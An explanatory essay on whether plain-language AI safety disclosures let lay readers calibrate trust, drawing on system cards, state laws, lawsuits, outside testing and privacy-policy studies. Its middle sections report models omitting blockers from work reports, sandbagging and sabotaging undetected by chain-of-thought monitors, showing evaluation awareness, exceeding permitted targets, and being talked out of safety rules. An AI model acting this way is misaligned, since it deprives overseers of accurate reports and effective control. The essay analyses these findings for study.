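# Whether lay readers can calibrate trust from plain-language AI safety disclosures

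## What calibrated trust means and how to measure it

A safety disclosure is an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's published account of the dangers it has looked for in its models, the tests it has run and the safeguards it has added. Many disclosures are technical, but developers also put some of this material into plain language, which means wording and layout that let the intended readers find, understand and use what they need. Here the intended readers are lay readers, people with no training in AI or risk analysis who may use an AI system or be affected by someone else's use of one.

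Lay readers cannot inspect a model or repeat its developer's tests, so they have to decide how far to trust it. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what the system or developer deserves. A plain-language disclosure might improve calibration by helping readers tell safer developers from riskier ones, or it might just raise their trust in every developer, including careless ones. Researchers cannot distinguish these effects by measuring only whether trust rose, because trust in a good developer rises in both cases.

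### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The vocabulary of calibrated trust comes from research on machines much older than chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of people trusting machines too much and too little. Pilots failed to take manual control while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of a cruise ship, the Royal Majesty, let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of handing over the task or acting on the machine's output.

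Trust and reliance often go together, but a person can have one without the other. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it because switching it on takes too long. Experiments on AI tend to blur the distinction. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the AI's advice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of the reasoning that AI systems display alongside their answers, measures trust separately. It records whether participants spot an error in the reasoning and whether they agree with the verdict, and also asks, on a seven-point scale, whether they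 would trust the system with similar judgements.

Neither what people say nor what they do is a reliable measure of trust on its own. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) noted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that people who tell pollsters they mistrust the drug industry mostly keep taking its medicines, although they could refuse. She argued that when people have no choice, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. This matters for AI disclosures because many lay readers never chose the system that affects them. When a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, applicants make no decision to rely on it that a researcher could observe, so the researcher can measure only what they report.

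Trustworthiness, unlike trust and reliance, is a property of the system or developer. It is the degree to which the system or developer deserves trust for a given purpose, and the purpose is essential to the definition. In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill remarked that the sensible reply to "Do you trust elementary school teachers?" is "To do what?" She would trust a certain teacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. Lee and See call this specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole machine. A chatbot may deserve trust with a recipe but not with a drug dose. A developer that is good at reducing wrong answers may be bad at keeping its model out of the hands of people who want to build weapons. The question "Do you trust this company's AI?" does not distinguish between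 these purposes.

O'Neill argues in the talk that the right aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", and her main target is the common view that society needs more trust. Clients of the financier Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted him too much and lost their savings to his fraud. She reasons that an institution can't produce trust directly, because other people give it. The institution can be trustworthy and provide evidence that people can use to judge whether it is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. A disclosure that leads readers to trust a developer less has therefore done its job if the developer deserved less trust.

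The hard part is finding out how much trust a developer deserves. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill said that pollsters can easily measure trust, but that little is known about trustworthiness. In a 2007 poll, 90% of British respondents trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. Polls can't identify which doctors or journalists are truthful, because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness to succeed.

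Publishing more information does not solve this by itself. O'Neill noted in 2002 that reported trust had fallen as institutions became more open. This is weak evidence, since she also thinks such polls are a poor guide to where people actually place their trust. She argues more convincingly, without relying on polls, that people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to a particular source and check it in some way, and that a flood of uncheckable information doesn't let them do this.

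### From noticing a disclosure to trusting accurately

When a developer publishes a safety disclosure, readers may notice it, understand it, and change how far they trust the developer because of it, and their trust may become more accurate as a result. Success at any of these steps is weak evidence of success at the next.

People cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues such as an accuracy figure, a familiar brand or a paragraph about testing, as the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) explains. The trustworthiness assessment model in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) formalises this process as a match or mismatch between a system's actual and perceived trustworthiness. *Trust in AI* (2024), a review that draws on earlier work in the same line, lists four conditions for an accurate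 judgement: the cue must be relevant to how well the system performs, it must be available, and the person must both detect it and interpret it correctly.

Suppose a developer's summary mentions 400 safety tests. Many readers will scroll past the sentence, but others will notice it, remember the number, understand what it means and trust the developer more. If careless developers also run 400 tests, only easier ones, readers cannot use the number to tell careful developers from careless ones. The readers who noticed it would pass a comprehension test (a study in which intended readers use a text to answer questions or decide cases, scored against right answers), but their trust has risen without becoming more accurate. The cue was available, and they detected it and read it correctly, but it was not relevant to how careful the developer is.

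Trust can also change without any understanding of the system. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), a comparison of a university's own chatbot with ChatGPT, notes that features such as interface design can strongly influence how trustworthy a system seems, even though they have little to do with its real qualities.

Testing whether people's trust is accurate requires varying the system's real quality. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022), Liao and Sundar propose changing the attribute that a cue is supposed to reflect and measuring whether people's trust changes consistently with it. They treat calibration as a matter of degree. Showing users an accuracy figure may bring their trust closer to the model's real ability than showing only its predictions, though neither will make trust match that ability perfectly. Few researchers have quantified calibration. *Understanding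 AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on the ethics and fairness of AI, concludes that the field still lacks concrete measures for comparing actual with perceived trustworthiness.

### Discrimination and average shift

A simple version needs only two developers, A and B, where A is in fact the safer. Let $T_A$ and $T_B$ be the mean trust that readers report in each after reading a text about it, and let $T_A^0$ and $T_B^0$ be the mean trust of comparable readers who saw no text. Discrimination is the difference in trust between the more and the less trustworthy developer:

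$$D = T_A - T_B$$

Average shift is the change in trust that the text causes across both:

$$S = \frac{(T_A - T_A^0) + (T_B - T_B^0)}{2}$$

Here is a constructed example, with trust on a scale from 0 to 100. No real study produced these figures.

| | Trust in A (safer) | Trust in B (riskier) | Discrimination | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 50 | 50 | 0 | n/a |
| Text 1 | 65 | 64 | 1 | +14.5 |
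| Text 2 | 62 | 38 | 24 | 0 |

Text 1 raises trust in A by 15 points and trust in B by 14, so readers become much more trusting but almost no better at telling the developers apart. Text 2 raises trust in A by 12 points and lowers trust in B by 12, so readers get better at telling them apart while their average trust stays the same.

Two natural ways of running the study would get this wrong. A researcher who tested the texts on developer A alone would see gains of 15 and 12 points and conclude that text 1 is slightly better. A researcher who included both developers but reported only mean trust would see 50 before text 2 and 50 after it, and conclude that text 2 does nothing. The case for text 2 appears only when the study includes a developer that deserves less trust and reports its result separately. (It also takes enough readers to tell a gap of 1 point from chance.)

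Readers here start with equal trust in both developers, so the average shift $S$ and the discrimination $D$ fully describe the result: trust in A changes by $S + D/2$ and trust in B by $S - D/2$. If readers already favoured one developer, the relevant measure would be the gain in discrimination, $D - (T_A^0 - T_B^0)$. A text can both shift average trust and improve discrimination. For example, if trust in both developers started at 50 and a text moved it to 70 for A and left it at 50 for B, the discrimination would be 20 and the average shift +10.

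A positive average shift can improve calibration if readers started out unreasonably suspicious of both developers. Lee and See's paper-mill operators might have benefited from such a shift. The concern is a reassurance effect, in which trust rises whether or not the disclosed facts justify it. In the example, the sign of this effect is the 14-point rise in trust that text 1 produces for the riskier developer.

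*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with results close to the pattern of text 2, though it measured reliance rather than stated trust. In it, 330 people each made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could answer each one themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Showing an accuracy score for each system made no significant difference to how often people delegated. The scores did help people choose between systems, making them less likely to delegate to a bad one, but their overall level of reliance was still wrong. They delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common.

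Lee and See plot trust against capability. Calibrated trust is the diagonal line where the two match, points above it are overtrust, and points below it are distrust. They use a separate term, resolution, for how much trust changes as capability varies. Discrimination is resolution in the case of two developers. A set of judgements can have good resolution and still lie far from the diagonal.

In a second constructed example, two AI systems give seriously wrong answers at true rates of 2 and 10 per 1,000. After reading a disclosure about each, people estimate 20 and 100 per 1,000. They rank the systems correctly and get the fivefold ratio right, but both estimates are ten times too high. These estimates would help someone choose between the systems but could mislead someone deciding whether to use either one. A person willing to accept 15 serious errors per 1,000 answers would reject both,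 although both meet that standard. Underestimates are more dangerous, because people who put the rates at 0.2 and 1 per 1,000 would skip checks they ought to make. The example also shows that more discrimination isn't always better, since the readers who overestimated see a gap of 80 errors per 1,000 where the real gap is 8.

Trust ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 can show whether readers trust one developer more than another and whether their trust changes. They can't show whether readers trust a developer the right amount, because no fact about the developer makes 62 the correct rating. To test that, a study has to ask a question with a true answer, such as how many of 1,000 replies contain a serious error.

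### Risks with no known rate

Testers can measure how often a model gives wrong answers by asking it questions whose answers they already know and counting the failures. The count depends on which questions they choose and what they class as a failure. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compared lay people's trust in a skin-lesion classifier with six different performance benchmarks. Having several benchmarks is awkward, but much better than having none.

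Readers' trust is hard to check against observed frequencies for the gravest risks in safety disclosures, because these events are very rare or have never happened. One such risk is catastrophic misuse, such as a model helping someone make a weapon that kills thousands of people. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes in ways the developer cannot stop. If each use has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, and uses are independent, the chance of $n$ uses without one is $(1-p)^n$, which drops below 5% only once $p$ exceeds roughly $3/n$. So a million uneventful uses cannot rule out, at the 5% level, a rate of nearly three catastrophes per million uses, which would mean about 300 catastrophes over a hundred million uses. Even this weak bound assumes that future uses resemble past ones, which is unlikely when models change and people who want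 to misuse them learn.

Benk and Sokol use a distinction from decision theory between risk, where all the possible outcomes are known; ambiguity, where the probabilities are unknown but knowable; and uncertainty, where the possible outcomes are neither known nor knowable. An error rate that nobody has measured yet is a case of ambiguity, because testing can reveal it. Loss of control looks more like uncertainty. They argue that calibration requires a fixed reference point and someone who can judge what is correct, so it fails for ill-defined problems. They write about people who use an AI's advice to make decisions, but the argument also applies to people judging a developer.

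Hullman, Kale and Hartline hold that studies without a fully specified decision problem cannot support rigorous claims about how well people decide, and that readers should take them as mainly descriptive. Benk and Sokol reject this view, objecting that it excludes the situations that matter most. For catastrophic risks, the stricter view still seems right, within limits. A researcher can report that a disclosure raised trust by 14 points, but needs a substitute for the missing rate to claim that it moved trust towards the truth, and every available substitute is imperfect.

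Expert rankings are the most obvious benchmark for lay trust. A researcher asks specialists to order developers by how well they control a given risk, then checks whether lay readers of the disclosures arrive at the same order. But a ranking doesn't show how safe any developer is in absolute terms. Specialists may agree that A is safer than B without knowing whether either is acceptable. They may also all be wrong, particularly if they rely on the same published documents as everyone else. In a 2009 lecture, O'Neill mocks the claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. Specialists are better informed than biscuit buyers, but their agreement still shows what they believe, not whether they are right.

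Rankings also hide assumptions. O'Neill's example is a league table that ranks schools by exam passes, which treats a pass in any subject as equivalent. Anyone ranking AI developers on a single scale would have to decide how much protection against misuse makes up for a given weakness in controlling the model. In a note to *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), O'Neill adds that consumer rankings help people place trust only if a representative sample of respondents has rated standardised products. An AI model is hardly standardised if its developer keeps updating it.

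Researchers can avoid some of this by using verifiable facts about practices, such as whether an outside group tested the model before release and whether the developer published the tests that its model failed. They can ask whether readers trust a developer more when such facts are in its favour, and readers can in principle check the facts, which is what O'Neill asks for. Lee and See distinguish trust based on performance (what a system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Judging a developer by its practices means using process where information about performance is missing. But without a measured rate of catastrophe, nobody can show how much any one practice lowers it. Developers also have reason to game the indicators. O'Neill observed in 2002 that if one exam board sets easier papers, schools have reason to choose it even when the syllabus is worse.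 A developer choosing among outside testers has a similar reason to pick a lenient one.

The strength of the evidence can also serve as a benchmark. Suppose two disclosures both claim that a model gives no useful help to weapon makers. One claim rests on a few tests by the developer's own staff, and the other on months of work by independent specialists with full access to the model. A well-calibrated reader believes the better-supported claim more. The researcher writes both versions and knows which deserves more belief, so the kind of test that Liao and Sundar describe becomes possible again. But the reader's trust is now calibrated to the claim rather than to the danger. Strong evidence can show that a model is hazardous, and a harmless model can have little evidence behind it, so a reader who weighs evidence perfectly still does not know how likely a disaster is. Deciding what counts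 as strong evidence also depends on expert opinion again in close cases. This is probably the most usable of the substitutes for lay readers, since a study can stick to differences in evidence so large that hardly any expert would dispute them.

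## What AI developers publish about safety, and for whom

In late 2026, a lay reader who wants to know how safe a chatbot is can find at least five kinds of document from its developer, but developers write most of them mainly for other readers.

The launch announcement, a web page that presents a new model to customers, is probably the document most people see. It covers safety as one topic among several. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, the section on safety and alignment is sixth of seven, just before the prices. (Alignment means how far a model does what people intend, including when it works unsupervised.) OpenAI addresses the reader as a customer, calling Astra its model "for your hardest projects".

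A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. It is far longer than an announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to more than 70 pages, with about two for the opening overview and nearly 30 for results on how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that the material on biology alone fills pages 7 to 22 of that card. One of the biology tests asked the model to predict which hypotheses a set of 21 unpublished lab results would support. Few lay readers could tell whether a given score on that test should worry them.

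OpenAI has started to put a short list in front of the long document. The card for GPT-5.6, an earlier model, opened with "the six most important things to know". For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also published the list as a separate web page, *Safety overview* (2026), which makes seven points in fewer than a thousand words. It comes closest of all these documents to a plain-language disclosure, but only part of it is in plain language. OpenAI explains what the Critical level of hacking ability means in practice and defines "sandbagging" as deliberately underperforming in tests, but doesn't explain "checkpoint encryption" (scrambling the stored copies of a model so that thieves can't use them) or "Pareto improvement" (getting better at one thing without getting worse at another). OpenAI also doesn't say who the page is for.

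A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for which risks to test for and what to do when a model reaches a danger threshold. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that both new models "meet the Critical threshold" for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Meeting a higher threshold means that a model could do more damage and needs stronger safeguards, but a newcomer could easily misread it as passing a demanding test, which is how the phrase sounds in everyday English.

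Developers less often publish risk reports, in which they argue for a conclusion about how much danger their models pose rather than listing test results. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. The argument is long and technical, and other safety researchers are best placed to find flaws in it.

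Company safety pages describe a developer's methods in general terms. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, covers how the company contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and guards against misuse after release. A page like this is easier to follow than a system card but is weaker evidence, because nearly any developer can describe monitoring and containment, and a lay reader can't tell from the description whether the measures work.

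### GPT-6.2 in its announcement and its system card

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. Three of the card's findings on alignment show how much a reader's conclusions can depend on how far they read.

In its announcement, OpenAI reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The highlights at the start of the system card, which the blogger Mowshowitz reproduces, also describe the alignment scores as similar. A lay reader of either document would reasonably infer that the new models are about as safe as the old one. Mowshowitz, who reads system cards closely, concludes from the same sentence that similar scores "indicate we are losing ground", because he expects the challenge to get harder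 and tests to become more misleading as models improve. He may be wrong, but his reading depends on background knowledge that a lay reader could not get from a short summary, however carefully they read it.

The second finding, on honesty in reporting work, is that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked them, such as a missing file. The announcement reports this and adds that instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Lay readers can act on this by checking whether the model had everything it needed before they accept that a job is finished. Because the fix is in Codex, they can't assume it applies wherever else they use the model.

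In the system card's highlights, OpenAI describes the same problem as omitting known obstacles, but it titles what appears to be the detailed section "Blocker Deception". Because deception suggests intent, while an omission might be careless, two lay readers could form quite different ideas of the model's character depending on which phrase they read, even though both phrases describe the same test results.

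The third finding affects how far readers can rely on the first. According to the system card's highlights, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing that it was being evaluated. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

Take the worst case, in which a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Let $a$ be the share of tests it recognises and $r$ the rate at which it misbehaves when it suspects nothing. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of

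$$m = (1-a)\,r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{m}{1-a}.$$

An old model might recognise 50% of its tests and a new one 80%, while both misbehave in 1% of all tests. If they misbehave only in tests they don't recognise, the old model does so in 2% of those tests and the new one in 5%. These numbers are invented, and a model that recognises a test may well behave as it would have anyway. Still, readers need to consider "similar scores" and "more evaluation awareness" together, because someone who knew only the scores would think the two models equally safe, and would be less sure after learning about the difference in awareness.

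None of this suggests that OpenAI concealed the finding. It is the fifth of seven highlights at the front of the card, next to a statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is better in some tests at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The highlights also say that OpenAI found the models had become easier to talk out of their safety rules in some respects, and that it adjusted when they refuse requests. Mowshowitz, who is generally critical, praises the company for reporting this plainly. The difficulty for a lay reader is realising that the fifth highlight changes the meaning of the third.

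### GPT-6 Astra, the standard of comparison

"About the same as GPT-6 Astra" is only informative to readers who know how GPT-6 Astra did. Other readers have to look up OpenAI's descriptions of the older model from September, which appeared in at least three places.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". It supports the alignment claim with a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without the released product's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The passage doesn't give the number of attempts, which matters because, by the reasoning on rare events in the previous section, even zero failures in 100 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

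The safety overview also reports a broader test, in which OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The two results can both be right because they come from different tests. But a reader who saw only the first might think OpenAI had solved the problem, while one who saw the second would think it had halved it. The second is probably the better guide to everyday use, because it covers ordinary work, whereas the first tests a single trap.

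The overview is also fairly frank. Two of its seven headings are unwelcome news: the model has reached the Critical level for hacking, and its "monitorability has decreased". When testers told GPT-6 Astra to avoid detection, it could underperform on purpose, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI adds that these results come mostly from tests with such instructions. Four of the other headings report improvements, and the last announces wider monitoring.

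Readers also saw different versions depending on when they looked. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to add a pointer to the limits of its alignment tests, including "the limitations introduced by evaluation awareness". The overview dated 3 September has no such sentence. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also raised a coding score in the launch announcement from 57.7% to 57.9% after publication, a trivial change that few readers would have noticed.

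The long document doesn't always fill the gaps in the short ones either. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune that the GPT-6 Astra card had "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal test of hallucination (making up facts) and didn't give the number of questions. Without that number, even an expert can't work out the score's margin of error.

Nearly all the comparisons are with OpenAI's own earlier models, which is a larger problem for calibrated trust. Five of the seven points in the overview compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol or with its predecessors in general, and none compares it with a model from Anthropic or Google. A lay reader could use these points to tell a newer OpenAI model from an older one, but they offer almost no help to someone choosing between chatbots from different developers. OpenAI does claim an advantage over everyone else with the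 phrase "world's most aligned", but the result that follows is another comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the law requires

The law requires developers to publish some of these documents. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that states the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, and explains how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can redact trade secrets and details that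 would endanger security, but must describe and justify what it removes.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. This part of the law therefore doesn't cover misleading statements about, for example, how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

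In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Whoever was right, the group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published commitments that outsiders could compare with its conduct. The law may therefore benefit lay people who never read a developer's safety framework, if someone else reads it and complains.

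Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The state's attorney general will be able to sue developers that make false statements or fail to report.

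In the European Union, the fullest safety information goes to a regulator instead of the public. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to send the EU's AI Office a detailed framework and a report on each of their riskiest models. They agree to publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. The summary of a model report should describe the results and safeguards in general terms.

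None of these three measures requires that the public be able to understand what developers publish, or that anyone test whether they do. SB 53 comes closest by requiring developers to publish their frameworks "clearly and conspicuously", but this concerns how easily people can find a document, not whether they can understand it, so a developer could comply with a 70-page card that no lay reader finishes. Another part of the AI Act requires the instructions supplied with a high-risk system to be comprehensible to the organisations that deploy it, but those are businesses and public bodies, not the people the system affects.

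A developer can publish a long document for specialists and a tested summary for everyone else. OpenAI already produces both, though its summary is untested. There is a reasonable case for leaving lay readers out, because catastrophic risk is hard to assess and regulators, journalists and rival researchers are better at spotting a weak argument. Simplifying everything for the public might remove details these specialists need, but a separate summary leaves the full document intact.

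### The attorneys general's suits

Consumer protection law deals more directly with what ordinary people take from a company's statements. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Phillips (2026) reports in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* that they accuse the company of violating state consumer protection laws. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, said that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while it does these things.

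The suits go beyond safety statements. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) describes them as part of a campaign that began with social media and had already led Meta to agree to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. The Associated Press reports in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) that the states also object to the company's work on agents that can hack. Florida had already sued in June and British Columbia in September. California's attorney general, whose office also enforces SB 53, followed in November. ABC 10 News San Diego's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) lists deceptive safety claims among the accusations.

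OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it had introduced in August. It also said that no system can be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards. Lay readers can't easily check the comparison with other products, since they would need to know what protections those products have and how well each works.

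The accusations are unproven, and a complaint is not evidence of how readers interpreted OpenAI's statements. But the legal theory is very close to a claimed reassurance effect, because the states allege that the company led people to trust the product more than it deserved. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's test, which many states follow, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. Even a literally true statement can be deceptive if it gives a false overall impression. Lawyers in deception cases often commission a kind of comprehension test, a survey that asks consumers what they understood an advertisement to mean. The risk of a lawsuit may therefore give a developer a better reason than SB 53 does to test its safety statements on lay readers, though it may also just persuade the developer to write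 less or to qualify every claim heavily.

### Relying on outside checkers

A lay reader could skip all of these documents and rely on someone who has examined the model, as people do with most technical risks. Few airline passengers, for example, read maintenance records. The reader would then have to judge whether to trust that person, which is easier if the person is independent, has good access to the model and can publish unfavorable findings.

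SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what such a check can achieve. SecureBio tests whether AI models could help people misuse biology. OpenAI gave it access on 26 October and received its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The testers tried several versions of the model with different safeguards switched off, so they could assess the model's own training to refuse dangerous requests separately from the filters that screen its conversations. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards of the public product had refused throughout.

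That repair benefits users even if they never hear of SecureBio. The report is a more limited guide to trust, because it covers one kind of danger in one model after 18 days of testing, and SecureBio published it about two weeks after the model became available to the public. Readers also need to understand the two layers. Otherwise they may be too alarmed that the model rarely refused, not knowing that the filters were off, or too reassured that it refused every request, not knowing that it did so only after the testers had reported the failure.

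The terms of access affect how much readers can trust an outside evaluation. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, review its 2025 pilot report on sabotage. METR published its own assessment, agreeing with the overall conclusion but disputing parts of the argument. This is more useful than a line in a system card that mentions outside testing, because readers can see where the reviewer disagreed. METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 came with stricter conditions. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, and that its conclusions depended partly on company assurances METR could not check. Both reports count as independent evaluations, but they warrant different degrees of trust, and readers can only know this if the evaluator states the conditions.

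Even a checker that is free to publish everything it finds depends on the company for access. The company decides which versions the checker sees and for how long, and might not invite back a checker that embarrasses developers too often. METR's reports are also written for people who follow the field.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which gives companies letter grades and is much easier to read than the system cards. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of eight experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators, grouped into areas such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five grades in the D range. Unlike the system cards, the index compares developers with one another, so it directly addresses which ones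 deserve more trust. Because even the best companies fall well short of an A, the index is unlikely to give readers false reassurance about the industry as a whole.

The letter grades, however, don't distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI, and they apply to companies, while a reader may want to know about a particular model or use. They also depend on how the graders weigh present harms against possible future catastrophes, which is the problem O'Neill found in school league tables. (Letter grades for single models, which test organisations award from benchmark scores, have related problems.) The panel works largely from what companies publish or tell the institute, and information sharing is one of the areas it grades. A developer could therefore raise its grade by disclosing more without making its models any safer. That may be a good incentive, but it means the index, which was meant to save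 people from reading companies' documents, partly measures those documents.

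## Privacy policies and privacy labels

Privacy policies are much older than AI safety disclosures but closely resemble them. Both are a company's descriptions, often required by law, of its own conduct on matters that outsiders can't easily check, and few of the people affected read them. Browsing records from 2007 show that American households opened the licence agreement on 63 of 131,729 visits to software retailers' websites, or about one visit in 2,000. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) reports these figures in a review for the British government. It cites no similar field study of privacy policies but predicts that people will neglect them too.

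Lawmakers and consumer groups have mostly responded by asking for shorter, clearer policies. Researchers have tested this remedy many times, and whether it worked has depended heavily on what they asked people to do with the text.

### Ben-Shahar and Chilton's experiment

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested simpler privacy notices in a setting where people had good reason to be careful. A market research firm ran their online survey about risky sexual behaviour, with 1,484 participants. The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes the set-up. The survey was supposedly meant to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Respondents saw one of six versions of a privacy notice, while a control group saw a blank screen. Every version had the same alarming terms, under which the people running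 the survey would sell the answers, give them to insurance companies and not keep them secure.

The versions differed only in presentation. One followed all the usual advice on writing a clear notice, such as using informative titles, concrete examples and a readable font, and another followed none of it. Another version used a warning box that listed just the five terms people would least expect.

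The warning box improved comprehension a little. Respondents who saw it answered 1.53 of 5 questions about the policy correctly, compared with an average of less than 1 in the other groups, but they gave away sensitive information at about the same rate as everyone else. The simpler formats also made little or no difference to what respondents thought their rights were. Chilton told the law school that people were "very pleased with our policy", and that the group with the blank screen was also satisfied. A developer therefore learns very little from a survey in which readers say they are happy with its safety page.

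Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that mandatory disclosure fails. He and Chilton worried that readers would distrust a result that agreed with him, so they circulated the paper before collecting the data. The law blog post *Privacy Boilerplate* (2015) quotes the abstract from that stage, in which the formats have "[no/a limited/a substantial]" effect. This is good evidence that they didn't adjust the design to suit the results.

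Ben-Shahar's experiment is mainly evidence about attention. He says himself that consumers don't read the warning in any format. Because even the best-informed group got more than two-thirds of the questions wrong, the result can't show what people do with a warning they have understood. The experiment also didn't involve any companies' behaviour. It therefore doesn't justify the much broader conclusion in Ben-Shahar (2017), *The Failure of Transparency*, his testimony to the US Congress, that disclosure rules are "entirely ineffective" and that simplified privacy notices will change neither consumers' behaviour nor companies'.

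The result probably also applies to a safety notice that interrupts someone who has already decided to do something, such as start their first chat. *User-friendly yet rarely read* (2022) reports a similar outcome for a real chatbot that a large American health insurer was developing. Simpler wording and layout helped users who read the consent screens understand how the company might use their data, but most users still missed important information. The result applies less well to someone who looks for a safety page, such as a parent deciding whether a child should use a chatbot, because that person already wants the information.

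### People who read a policy and still misjudged it

Getting people to read a policy is not enough either, because they may still misunderstand it. Korunovska, Kamleitner and Spiekermann (2020), in *The Challenges and Impact of Privacy Policy Comprehension*, gave users of a social network a short, simple, unavoidable policy and varied how well it protected their privacy. Half of the participants misunderstood it. When the policy allowed the company to reuse their data for other purposes, participants remembered it as more protective than it was and unwittingly uploaded more data. They became less careful where the risk was greater, which is worse than failing to distinguish between more and less protective policies.

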